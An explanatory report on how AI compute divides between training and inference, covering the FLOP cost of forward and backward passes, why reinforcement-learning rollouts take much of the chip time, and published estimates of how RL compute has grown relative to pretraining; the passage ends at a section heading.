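# Reinforcement-learning rollouts, synthetic data and the line between training and inference compute

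## Training, inference and the two kinds of AI spending

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, need enormous amounts of computing, or "compute". Compute is Anthropic's biggest expense, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, which uses the term to include the chips, data centres and power needed to train models and run them for customers. Training means making a model, and inference means running a trained model to produce output.

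Training a leading model now involves having it generate a great deal of text, which is inference whoever the text is for. The usual division of AI budgets into training, which improves models, and inference, which answers customers, was roughly accurate for some years but is therefore now a poor guide.

### What one token costs

A language model processes and generates tokens, which are small units of text, code or images. The model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. To predict the next token, the chip sends the text through the model's layers one after another, multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights in each layer. This computation, called a forward pass, produces a set of probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand forward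 passes in sequence.

Almost all the arithmetic is in those multiplications, where each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. A forward pass through a model with N weights therefore takes about 2N floating-point operations (FLOP) per token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, uses this count. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, so for them N includes only the active weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models and the computing behind them, follows the same convention in *Estimation*.

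Training needs more. The software compares the model's probabilities with the token that really came next and calculates an error, the loss. The backward pass then runs from the last layer to the first and works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger. The result is the gradient. Each layer has to do two jobs here: pass the error down to the layer below, and find the gradient for its own weights. Each costs as much as the forward pass did. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for satellite data, gives the clearest derivation, for a layer that turns an input x into an output y with a table W of n weights, where L is the loss:

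| Step | Calculation | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | y = xWᵀ | 2n |
| Backward pass, error for the layer below | ∂L/∂x = (∂L/∂y)W | 2n |
| Backward pass, gradient for the layer's own weights | ∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂y)ᵀx | 2n |

For a model with N active weights, the forward pass takes 2N FLOP per token and the backward pass takes 4N, so training on a token takes about 6N FLOP, three times as many as generating one. With 100 billion active weights, generating a thousand tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and training on them takes 6 × 10¹⁴. The 6N rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* gives the general formula for total training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the data.

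The last step is the weight update, in which the software shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It does this once per batch, after combining the gradients from all the batch's tokens. As *What's the backward-forward FLOP ratio for neural networks* points out, the update therefore takes the same amount of compute whatever the batch size, while the compute for the passes grows with the batch. For large models with large batches, the update's share of the compute is negligible.

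The factor of three is a rule of thumb. To save memory, engineers often discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. This adds a second forward pass, so *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) puts the total at four times the computation of a single forward pass. The figure of 2N is also a simplification. It leaves out most of the computation for attention, the operation by which each token draws on the tokens before it, and that computation grows with the length of the text. By the formulas in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the omission is harmless while the text is much shorter than twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). At a width of 10,000, the omitted computation equals 2N at 120,000 tokens, so a long chain of reasoning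 can require well over 2N per token. The backward pass also takes twice as much attention computation as the forward pass, so the ratio of three still roughly holds.

A ratio in FLOP also differs from a ratio in money, because chips fall further short of their peak speed when they generate text than when they train on it. In training, the chip can work on all the tokens of a passage at once because the passage already exists, whereas in generation each token has to wait for the one before. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 per cent of peak. For reinforcement learning, which it calls inference-heavy, it assumes 5 to 20 per cent in the body and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix, a discrepancy that suggests how little is known. If training runs at 25 per cent of peak and generation at 10, a trained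 token takes as much chip time as 24N FLOP at full speed, and a generated token as much as 20N. This removes most of the threefold difference in FLOP, and if generation ran at 5 per cent, the generated token would cost more.

### From pretraining to serving

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text, with a forward and a backward pass for every token. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order as supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers, followed by reinforcement learning, a loop of generation, assessment and training. The model first writes several candidate answers to each prompt in a batch. Each complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. The answers are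 then scored, for example by a program that checks a mathematical result or runs tests on code, or by a second model that has learned which answers people prefer. A backward pass and a weight update make the high-scoring answers more likely, and the updated model starts the next round. Serving, which is inference for paying or free customers, begins when the developer releases the finished model.

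Until 2024 an outsider could fairly equate training compute with pretraining, and inference with customer use. The standard method of counting training compute was based on pretraining, the stage that used a huge body of text. Epoch AI's worked example is the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. It multiplies 25,000 tokens per batch by 300,000 steps, by 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token for a forward pass, and by three to account for the backward pass, giving about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The calculation includes no text generation by the model. Epoch AI's database still lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column. Some post-training methods didn't require the model to generate text either. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method, trains on a fixed set of better and worse answers.

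The equation was reasonable but never well documented, since companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute. It stopped being reasonable when reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 began to arrive at the end of 2024. These models owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning. Besta and colleagues now call reinforcement learning the computationally dominant form of post-training for such models, and say that most of its running time goes to generating text token by token.

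### The two buckets

Denain and Wu describe the popular picture of AI compute as "two big buckets: training and inference". They object that the training bucket includes much more than training. Before the final training run, a developer runs experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. They estimate that final runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on development compute in 2024.

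The picture persists because it seems to show how much of the money advances the frontier, meaning the most capable models. There is good reason to think compute drives their progress. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* calls the scaling of training runs, and of all research and development compute, "a crucial ingredient" of better capabilities. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) goes further and calls compute scaling the key physical trend behind frontier progress. A forecaster who accepts this can take a company's total compute, subtract what customers use and treat the remainder as the input to the next model. If customers use a growing share, the remainder grows more slowly than the total, and so, presumably, does progress.

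The subtraction needs a reliable figure for the customers' share, but the published figures measure different things. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference for its products and research and development, with more going to development the year before. *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), by the investment firm Activant Capital, puts inference at roughly two thirds of all AI compute, up from one third in 2023. Both figures could be right. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied frontier developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the rest includes a good deal of work that doesn't support the development of new frontier models, such as running openly available models or ranking posts and advertisements. Activant's figure therefore cannot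 be used as the share of compute that OpenAI or Anthropic devotes to customers.

Subtraction also assumes that any compute customers do not use could go to research. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through their own cloud services, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the developer may lack operational control over the chips involved and so may be unable to move them to research. Including or excluding these chips changes estimates of a developer's compute by some 10 to 25 per cent.

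### Four senses of "inference"

"Inference" has at least four meanings, so a percentage that is right under one can be badly wrong under another.

In the chapters that follow, "inference" on its own means the operation of running the forward pass without the backward pass and the weight update. Besta and colleagues remark in a footnote that the literature on reinforcement learning often reserves the word for the scoring stage, although the generation stage performs inference too, so they rename the scoring stage.

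Chip buyers apply the distinction between training and inference to hardware. A chip used for training has to hold the gradients, the running statistics that guide the weight update and the intermediate results of the forward pass, as well as the model itself. A chip that only generates doesn't need these extra data, but it has to fetch weights from memory quickly because it fetches them again for every token or small group of tokens. Some chips therefore suit generation better than training, but a developer can use the same chip to answer a customer's question in the afternoon and to generate rollouts at night.

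"Inference" can also mean computing done to serve customers rather than to build a better model. This is the sense that matters for forecasts, and it separates deployment spending from capability spending.

The last meaning is an accounting one. A recent example is Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 ahead of a planned sale of shares. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic books inference for paying customers as cost of revenue, and books training, research and its own staff's use of Claude as research and development. If an Anthropic engineer and a paying customer asked Claude the same question, the company would book the costs on different lines. Tom's Hardware estimates free use separately from cost of revenue, although it is plainly also inference for users. The filing does not disclose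 how the company divides the bill for compute, which it runs as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Where to draw the line is partly a matter of judgement. The finance newsletter OnlyCFO, in *Anthropic's S-1*, recalculates the company's margin with half of research and development moved into cost of revenue, because models go out of date so fast.

Four pieces of work show how the meanings come apart.

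| | Operation | Hardware it suits | Purpose | Accounting line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining step | Forward pass, backward pass and weight update; not inference | Training chips with ample memory and fast links between them | Capability | Research and development |
| RL rollout | Inference; the backward pass comes after scoring | Generation chips, which need fresh weights after each update | Capability | Research and development |
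| Synthetic document | Inference | Generation chips, which can be far from the training cluster | Capability | Research and development |
| Customer's answer | Inference | Generation chips that respond quickly | Deployment | Cost of revenue if the customer pays |

Generating reinforcement-learning rollouts and synthetic data is the same operation on a chip as answering a customer, but its cost belongs with pretraining in the budget because the output is used to train models. Suppose a developer has 100 chips and uses 30 for pretraining and other work with a backward pass, 20 for rollouts and synthetic data, and 50 for customers. Inference accounts for 70 per cent of the chips if they are counted by operation, and 50 per cent if they are counted by purpose. A forecaster who takes the 70 per cent for customer use would conclude that 30 chips are building the next model, when 50 are.

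An estimate of the split between training and inference that is based on company accounts should already count rollouts as research and development, so moving them there again would count them twice. An estimate based on the kind of chip sold, or on what a cloud company can observe of its tenants' workloads, may well wrongly count them as inference. The question is how much of the computing labeled inference is really spent on making better models, and which forecasts of frontier progress change once it is counted that way. The answer depends on how much of reinforcement learning is generation, how large reinforcement learning and synthetic data have become, and what the published figures were measuring.

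## Reinforcement-learning rollouts as generation work

Generation usually accounts for the smaller part of the FLOP in reinforcement learning but the larger part of the chip time, which is what a developer pays for. In published measurements for language models, its share of the time ranges from 23 per cent to more than 95 per cent.

### One step, from prompts to new weights

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Garg and Li, 2025) describes a step in which a model attempts four maths problems a hundred times each. If each of these 400 rollouts ran to 5,000 tokens, the model would write two million tokens before any of its weights changed. The usual number in production is lower, at 16 rollouts per prompt, according to *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ByteDance.

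The model makes several attempts because one score is hard to learn from on its own: a correct answer to an easy problem is no great achievement. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) therefore compares each rollout only with the others for the same prompt. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model in training.) DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, according to Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Once rollout i has its reward rᵢ, the software computes its advantage:

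Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ is the mean reward in the group, σ is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model attempts a problem four times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one attempt succeeds, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three succeed, each correct rollout gets only +0.58, because a success counts for less when it is more common in the group.

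If all four succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, although the chips have generated all four rollouts. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, call such groups degenerate, and they are common. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, adapted Alibaba's open Qwen3 models to reason in Cantonese, and tested 13,225 candidate problems before their main reinforcement-learning run. The model never solved 28.0 per cent of them and always solved another 18.4 per cent. Dropping these problems cut rollout compute by 46.4 per cent without losing any learning signal. But the trial itself took about 97,000 rollouts, more than the 57,600 in the 300-step run that followed on the larger model, at 192 rollouts a step.

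The advantages then steer the update, which makes tokens from rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and tokens from the others less likely. A limit on each token keeps the model from lurching. The software takes the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the current weights and its probability under the weights that generated it, and maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)A)

where the clip function holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good token has become 20 per cent more likely, pushing it further gains nothing. The bounds vary; these are the ones Cheng and colleagues used at first. The ratio requires the old probabilities, so either the generators record them or the trainer recomputes them with an extra forward pass.

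Scoring can take almost no time. When Cheng and colleagues checked answers to school arithmetic, 150 steps of scoring took 0.003 hours in total. Scoring takes longer when it requires running software tests or using a second model as a judge, which also generates text.

Finally, the trainer sends the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts, and the next step begins. For a model with 30 billion weights at two bytes each, this transfer is 60 gigabytes. The old rollouts are out of date because a slightly different model wrote them, so the model has to write new ones. He and colleagues say that a complete run typically goes through the whole set of prompts 50 to 100 times, with new answers each time.

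Patel and AJ expect leading American companies to stay with variants of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) rather than use GRPO. PPO is an older method that estimates advantages with a second model, the critic. This adds work on the training side, but the loop is the same.

### Why generation is slow for its FLOP

To generate one token, a chip has to read all the model's active weights from memory, and it does very little arithmetic with each. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 989 trillion FLOP a second and read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. For a model with 30 billion weights, or 60 gigabytes, reading the weights takes 18 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token, at two FLOP per weight, takes 0.06 milliseconds. If the chip worked on one rollout at a time, its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

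Batching helps because one read of the weights can serve every rollout in the batch. A batch of about 300 rollouts would keep this chip's arithmetic units busy. Garg and Li describe the same two regimes. With small batches, an extra rollout adds almost no delay because the processor is waiting for memory anyway. Beyond a certain size, each extra rollout slows the whole batch.

Memory limits how many rollouts a chip can run at once, because each rollout also needs its own cache, a store of intermediate results for all the tokens so far, which the chip reads again for every new token. DeepSeek-R1's cache is unusually compact, yet by the figures in *BatchGen* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) it takes 144 megabytes for a passage of 2,000 tokens. At 16,000 tokens that is more than a gigabyte. If the 30-billion-weight model needed as much, an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory would have room for the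 weights and about 17 full-length rollouts. Reading the weights and caches would take about 24 milliseconds and the arithmetic for 17 tokens about one millisecond, so the chip would run at roughly 4 per cent of its peak even with its memory full. Rollouts start short, so more of them fit early on.

In the update, where the text already exists, one read of the weights serves all 16,000 tokens of a rollout.

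Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse because they divide even a large batch among many blocks of weights, called experts. Xu and colleagues calculate that their system needs to process 16,384 tokens at once to keep every expert busy. A single long prompt can supply that many, but during generation each rollout supplies only one token at a time, so the system needs 16,384 simultaneous rollouts. A typical reinforcement-learning batch has 256 to 1,024.

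Speculative decoding is one way around the memory limit. The software guesses several tokens ahead, and the model checks them all in one forward pass. He and colleagues take the guesses from the model's previous answer to the same prompt, because they found that 75 to 95 per cent of the tokens can be reused. Together with better scheduling, this makes training up to 2.6 times faster. Wrong guesses still use FLOP, so the technique can save chip time while adding arithmetic.

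#### Stragglers

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the simplest form, the update cannot start until the last rollout has finished. Garg and Li had a Qwen model with 30 billion weights make 32 attempts at each of 40 arithmetic problems. About 99 per cent finished within 40 seconds. The last 1 per cent, about 13 attempts, took another 80 seconds, so the chips spent two thirds of the generation time on them.

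A system that serves customers would fill each free place with the next request, but a synchronous training batch has no more requests to add, so chips that finish early sit idle. In a run on maths problems, He and colleagues monitored 64 GPUs and found that the first to finish was idle for about 76 per cent of the rollout phase. With DeepSeek-R1 on 16 chips, Xu and colleagues found that the last eight or fewer rollouts, each longer than 40,000 tokens, accounted for 30 to 80 per cent of rollout time.

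Much of this waste is avoidable. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts the update with the short rollouts that finish first, which cuts the idle share from 74 per cent to under 6. Other systems generate and update at the same time on separate pools of chips. This usually means that some of the training text comes from out-of-date weights, and too much such text makes learning unstable.

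### The same step in FLOP and in chip time

Suppose the model generates each token once and the trainer trains on it once. Generation takes 2N FLOP per token and the update takes 6N, so generation accounts for 25 per cent of the FLOP. If the chips reach 5 per cent of their peak speed in generation and 30 per cent in the update, both within the ranges that Denain and Wu assume, generation takes as long as 40N FLOP would at peak speed, and the update as long as 20N. Generation therefore takes two thirds of the chip time.

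If the developer throws away half the rollouts, the model has to generate two tokens for each one it trains on, and both shares rise.

| | Generation | Update | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP, all rollouts used | 2N | 6N | 25% |
| Chip time, all rollouts used | 40N | 20N | 67% |
| FLOP, half the rollouts discarded | 4N | 6N | 40% |
| Chip time, half the rollouts discarded | 80N | 20N | 80% |

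For a model with 100 billion active weights and a billion tokens of training text, on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, the second row comes to about 46 chip-days of generation and 23 of updating.

More generally, if the model generates k tokens for each token it trains on, generation's share of the FLOP is k/(k + 3). If the update uses the chips q times as efficiently as generation does, generation's share of the chip time is kq/(kq + 3). In the example q is 6. Generation takes more than half the chip time whenever kq is greater than 3, which is a fairly easy condition to meet.

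It is plausible that a developer would discard half the rollouts. It may drop degenerate groups, rollouts from weights that are too old, or rollouts interrupted to avoid waiting, and failed runs add to the total. Cheng and colleagues used 1,223 GPU-hours on the final run of their larger model and about 775 on three failed attempts. Those attempts included updates as well as rollouts, so they increased total compute, but it is less clear that they increased generation's share of it.

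Recomputing the forward pass to save memory raises the update to about 8N, and an extra forward pass for the old probabilities brings it to 10N. Generation is then 2N of 12N, or 17 per cent of the FLOP, and about 55 per cent of the chip time at the same utilisation. Some developers also train on the same rollouts more than once, which lowers generation's share further.

### What the measurements found

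The published figures are shares of elapsed time. In most of these set-ups they are also shares of chip time, because the same chips alternate between generating and updating.

| Measured by | Model and length limit | Set-up | Generation's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 32 billion weights, 16,000 tokens | GRPO in veRL, an open-source training framework | 91% for maths, 84% for code |
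| He and colleagues | 32,000 tokens or more | As above | Over 95% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 16,000 tokens | Synchronous | Up to 70% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Short replies, modelled on production traffic | Synchronous, first 60 steps | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Longer chains of reasoning | As above | 58% |
| Cheng and colleagues, stage one | 8 billion weights, 4,096 tokens | GRPO on 4 GPUs, school arithmetic | 37% |
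| Cheng and colleagues, stage one | 30 billion weights, 3 billion active, 4,096 tokens | GRPO on 8 GPUs, school arithmetic | 23% |
| Cheng and colleagues, stage two | 8 billion weights, 16,384 tokens | GRPO on 8 GPUs, six kinds of task | 81% |
| Cheng and colleagues, stage two | 30 billion weights, 3 billion active, 16,384 tokens | GRPO on 16 GPUs, six kinds of task | 87% |

Xu and colleagues also say that rollouts take 60 to 80 per cent of training time, in a passage about DeepSeek-R1 on 16 GPUs, but they give no method or source for the figure. It is best read as an engineer's rule of thumb.

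Rollout length explains a good deal of the spread. The clearest case is the larger Cantonese model, where generation rose from 23 per cent of the time to 87 per cent between two stages that the same team ran on the same software. The number of chips, the tasks and some of the settings also changed. But in the second stage rollouts averaged about 3,700 tokens while a few reached the 16,384-token limit, and Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the elapsed time to those few.

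Rollout length hardly changes generation's share of FLOP, which stays near a quarter, because a rollout twice as long also gives the trainer twice as much text to train on. Longer rollouts do raise generation's share of time, because they take up more memory, which shrinks the batches, and because the gap between the typical rollout and the longest one grows. He and colleagues saw the average response grow from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 over 320 training steps, so a measurement from the first 60 steps, like that of Gholipour and colleagues, may understate generation's share of time in a long run.

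The shares also depend on what counts as generation. In the first stage on the larger Cantonese model, the update took 41 per cent of the time, generation took 23 per cent, and forward passes that only computed the probabilities of existing tokens took 28 per cent. Those passes are also inference as an operation, which brings inference to 51 per cent. Preparing for generation, which included waking the generating software and loading new weights, took 5 per cent of the time on the larger model and 15 per cent on the smaller one.

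The rollout figures also include idle time. He and colleagues found that leading systems leave more than 46 per cent of GPU resources idle. If all of that idleness fell within the rollout phase of their maths run, the phase's 91 percentage points would split about evenly between waiting and generation, at about 45 each, against 9 for everything else. Generation would still take about 83 per cent of the time the chips were working. By the formula above, a share of 91 per cent implies that kq is about 30. If the model trained on every token once, the update used the chips about 30 times as efficiently as generation did, with idle time counted as part of generation.

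He et al., Zhang et al. and Xu et al. all present software that speeds up rollouts, so they have a reason to choose workloads that rollouts dominate. Cheng et al. were only trying to build a Cantonese model, and the figures for their second stage were close to those from He et al. That makes a rollout share above 80 per cent believable for long reasoning on ordinary synchronous software. The evidence is weaker for the largest developers, because none of these measurements comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose engineers have strong reasons to remove idle time and may already have done so.

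Tasks with tools could move the figure either way. The measurements above mostly concern problems that a model answers in one go, whereas an agent acts, reads the result and acts again. Gholipour and colleagues say that such tasks also involve repeatedly reading a growing context and waiting for tools. Tools return text that the model didn't generate, which pushes k down. On the other hand, Patel and AJ say that tasks in which a model operates a computer often last several hours, and that most of the simulated environments run on ordinary processors. If a developer can't give the GPUs other rollouts in the meantime, the rollout phase gets longer while the GPUs do no more arithmetic.

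### AlphaZero's 5,000 generating chips

Generation dominated reinforcement learning well before language models used it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. Before each move in training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue, using the network to evaluate the positions it reached. The network was trained on the finished games, and the improved network played the next ones.

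DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips, to play the games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network, so almost 99 per cent of the chips were generating games. The number of chips is a crude measure of compute, because Google designed the first generation only to run trained networks and the second to train them as well.

However, the FLOP counts also suggest that generating games took far more compute than training on them. For chess, the trainer made 700,000 updates on batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions, drawn from 44 million games. That is about 65 positions per game. At three forward passes' worth of arithmetic per position, training took the equivalent of some 200 forward passes per game. Playing 65 moves at 800 simulations a move took up to 52,000 forward passes.

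A language model normally writes each token with one forward pass, which is why generation can be as little as a quarter of its reinforcement-learning FLOP. Generation would approach the share it had in AlphaZero only if the model generated hundreds of tokens for each one it trained on, for instance by searching through many attempts and keeping the best. Nearly all of AlphaZero's computing was inference if classified by operation or type of chip, but all of it was training if classified by purpose, because all 5,064 chips were used to build a better player and none served customers.

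## How large reinforcement learning has become and what it returns

Rollouts can take most of the chip time in reinforcement learning (RL) and still matter little to a developer's budget if RL is a small part of training, as it was in 2024. By early 2026, at least one company had reported using more compute for post-training than for pretraining. Whether RL keeps growing depends on how much a model improves with each increase in RL compute, and outsiders have only a handful of curves to judge that by.

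### From 1 per cent to parity

No frontier developer has published a full breakdown of a released model's compute into pretraining, rollouts and updates. Toby Ord notes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that OpenAI left the absolute numbers off the charts when it announced o1, its first reasoning model. The available evidence is a mixture of disclosures, company claims and outside estimates in different units.

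The firmest figure comes from DeepSeek. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company used 100,000 Nvidia H800 GPU-hours for the RL training of R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. That was 3.75 per cent of the compute for pretraining, which implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours of pretraining.

RL's share of FLOP was probably lower than its share of chip time. In the earlier example, generation ran at 5 per cent of peak and the update at 30 per cent. At those rates, a token that the model generates once and trains on once takes 8N FLOP, but uses as much chip time as 60N FLOP at full speed, so RL as a whole runs at about 13 per cent of peak. If pretraining ran at 30 per cent, R1-Zero's RL took less than 2 per cent of the pretraining FLOP.

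Only the growth in OpenAI's RL compute is public, not the amount. Khatri and colleagues put the increase from o1 to o3 at more than tenfold. As an illustration, Ord supposes that RL added 1 per cent to o1's pretraining compute and 10 per cent to o3's. These round numbers are hypothetical, but he says it is widely believed that o3's RL took much less than the roughly 10²⁵ FLOP of its pretraining.

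xAI seems to have gone further with Grok 4, since a chart in its launch video suggested that RL compute had caught up with pretraining compute. In November 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached this point but were probably not far off.

The clearest claim of 2026 comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor says it trained its coding model with 20 times as much RL as the previous version, on the same pretrained model, and that post-training took more compute than pretraining. For Composer 2.5, which followed in May, Cursor says that 85 per cent of the compute went into "additional training and RL". That figure covers more than RL, because Cursor starts from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and continues its pretraining on a mix of data weighted towards code before RL begins.

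| Date | Model | Size of RL or post-training | Unit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before September 2024 | Most language models | Post-training about 1% of pretraining | Compute, unspecified | Estimated by Epoch AI |
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1 | RL about 1% of pretraining | Compute, unspecified | Ord's illustration |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL 3.75% of pretraining | GPU-hours | Disclosed by DeepSeek |
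| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | RL at least 10 times o1's, perhaps 10% of pretraining | Compute, relative scale only | Growth claimed by OpenAI; share is Ord's illustration |
| July 2025 | xAI Grok 4 | RL about equal to pretraining | Compute, unspecified | Claimed by xAI, as Ord reads its chart |
| February 2026 | Cursor Composer 1.5 | Post-training more than pretraining | Compute, unspecified | Claimed by Cursor |
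| May 2026 | Cursor Composer 2.5 | Continued pretraining and RL together 85% of the total | Compute, unspecified | Claimed by Cursor |

The missing units matter most when RL and pretraining compute are nearly equal. If Grok 4's RL took as much chip time as its pretraining, the same utilisation rates would imply that it used about 44 per cent as many FLOP. If the two used equal FLOP, RL would have taken more than twice as much chip time.

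The table also gives a rough idea of how much of a training run is now inference. If rollouts take two thirds of RL chip time, a model that uses equal chip time for RL and pretraining uses a third of the total for inference. On the same assumption about rollouts, the share is about 2 per cent for R1-Zero and could be as high as 57 per cent for Composer 2.5, but only if nearly all of Composer 2.5's additional training was RL.

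### GPT-5's smaller training run

RL did not at first make the largest training runs larger. Epoch AI estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Every earlier GPT model had taken more than the one before.

RL was a cheap substitute for pretraining while developers used so little RL. In an example from Epoch AI, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the methods that produced reasoning models, the same $2 million of post-training could give the same performance with only $20 million of pretraining, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The dollar amounts are illustrative, and Epoch AI's notes put the real cost of GPT-4.5 closer to its estimate of about $500 million for Grok 4. The tenfold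 saving in pretraining is also rough, because it comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got an even better model, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. RL at a new scale needs many experiments, which take longer with a larger model because every rollout takes more compute. It also needs good tasks, which people have to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding.

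The saving applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on all development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. The size of OpenAI's final runs was therefore a misleading measure of its total development effort that year.

Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. In September 2025 it said such rates could not last much more than a year, because tripling post-training would soon mean almost tripling the whole training budget. It therefore expected training runs to start growing again, and the next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but outsiders cannot tell how much of its training was RL without a breakdown from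 the company.

### Ord's argument

Ord accepts that RL has given good returns on compute so far, but argues that those returns are about to become very poor. He compares giving a reasoning model more RL training with letting it write more tokens before it answers, both of which can improve its answers. Two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1 plot accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, against the compute used for each. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples of compute.

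With 100 times as much inference, accuracy rose from roughly 20 per cent to 80. With 100 times as much RL, it rose from about 33 per cent to 66. Ord concludes that RL must be scaled up by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference to produce the same gain. Going from 20 per cent to 80 would therefore take 100 times the inference or 10,000 times the RL.

His estimate slightly overstates how much RL a 60-point gain takes. A rise of 33 points over a hundredfold increase in RL is 16.5 points for each factor of ten, and at that rate a 60-point gain takes about 4,300 times as much RL. A later OpenAI chart, which shows o1 and o3 during training on another version of the exam, has scores rising from 26 per cent to 88 over a 10,000-fold increase, or about 7,400 times for 60 points. On either figure, a developer would still need thousands of times as much RL.

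Ord also compares finished models and finds that o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach a given score. This fits his rule that a tenfold increase in RL has about the same effect as a threefold increase in inference. GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The GPT-5 comparison supports the rule less than it seems to, because Ord used the rule itself to infer that GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3.

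He then estimates how much RL compute would match an increase in pretraining compute. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about a thousandfold increase in inference compute. If RL compute has to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute for the same gain, matching one of the GPT steps would take about a million times as much RL compute.

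None of this mattered while RL was a rounding error in the budget. The cost appears when RL reaches the size of pretraining, as simple addition shows:

| RL compute, as a multiple of pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Rise in the total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

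Ord estimates that by November 2025 developers had increased RL compute about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. If RL now accounts for half of that total, another million-fold increase would multiply the total by about half a million. Grok 4 was trained on 200,000 GPUs, and Ord calculates that a further million-fold increase there would mean replacing each GPU with five data centres of 200,000 GPUs each and using five years of the world's electricity.

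Ord therefore expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, from another 10 or 100 times more RL, and then the end of cheap RL scaling. Models could still reason for longer, but the developer pays for that every time someone uses the model. Ord thinks RL's most important effect may be that it made longer reasoning possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens as the model it was probably built on. Most of its improvement came from the extra tokens, and the rest from better performance at the same length.

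### What the OpenAI curves can bear

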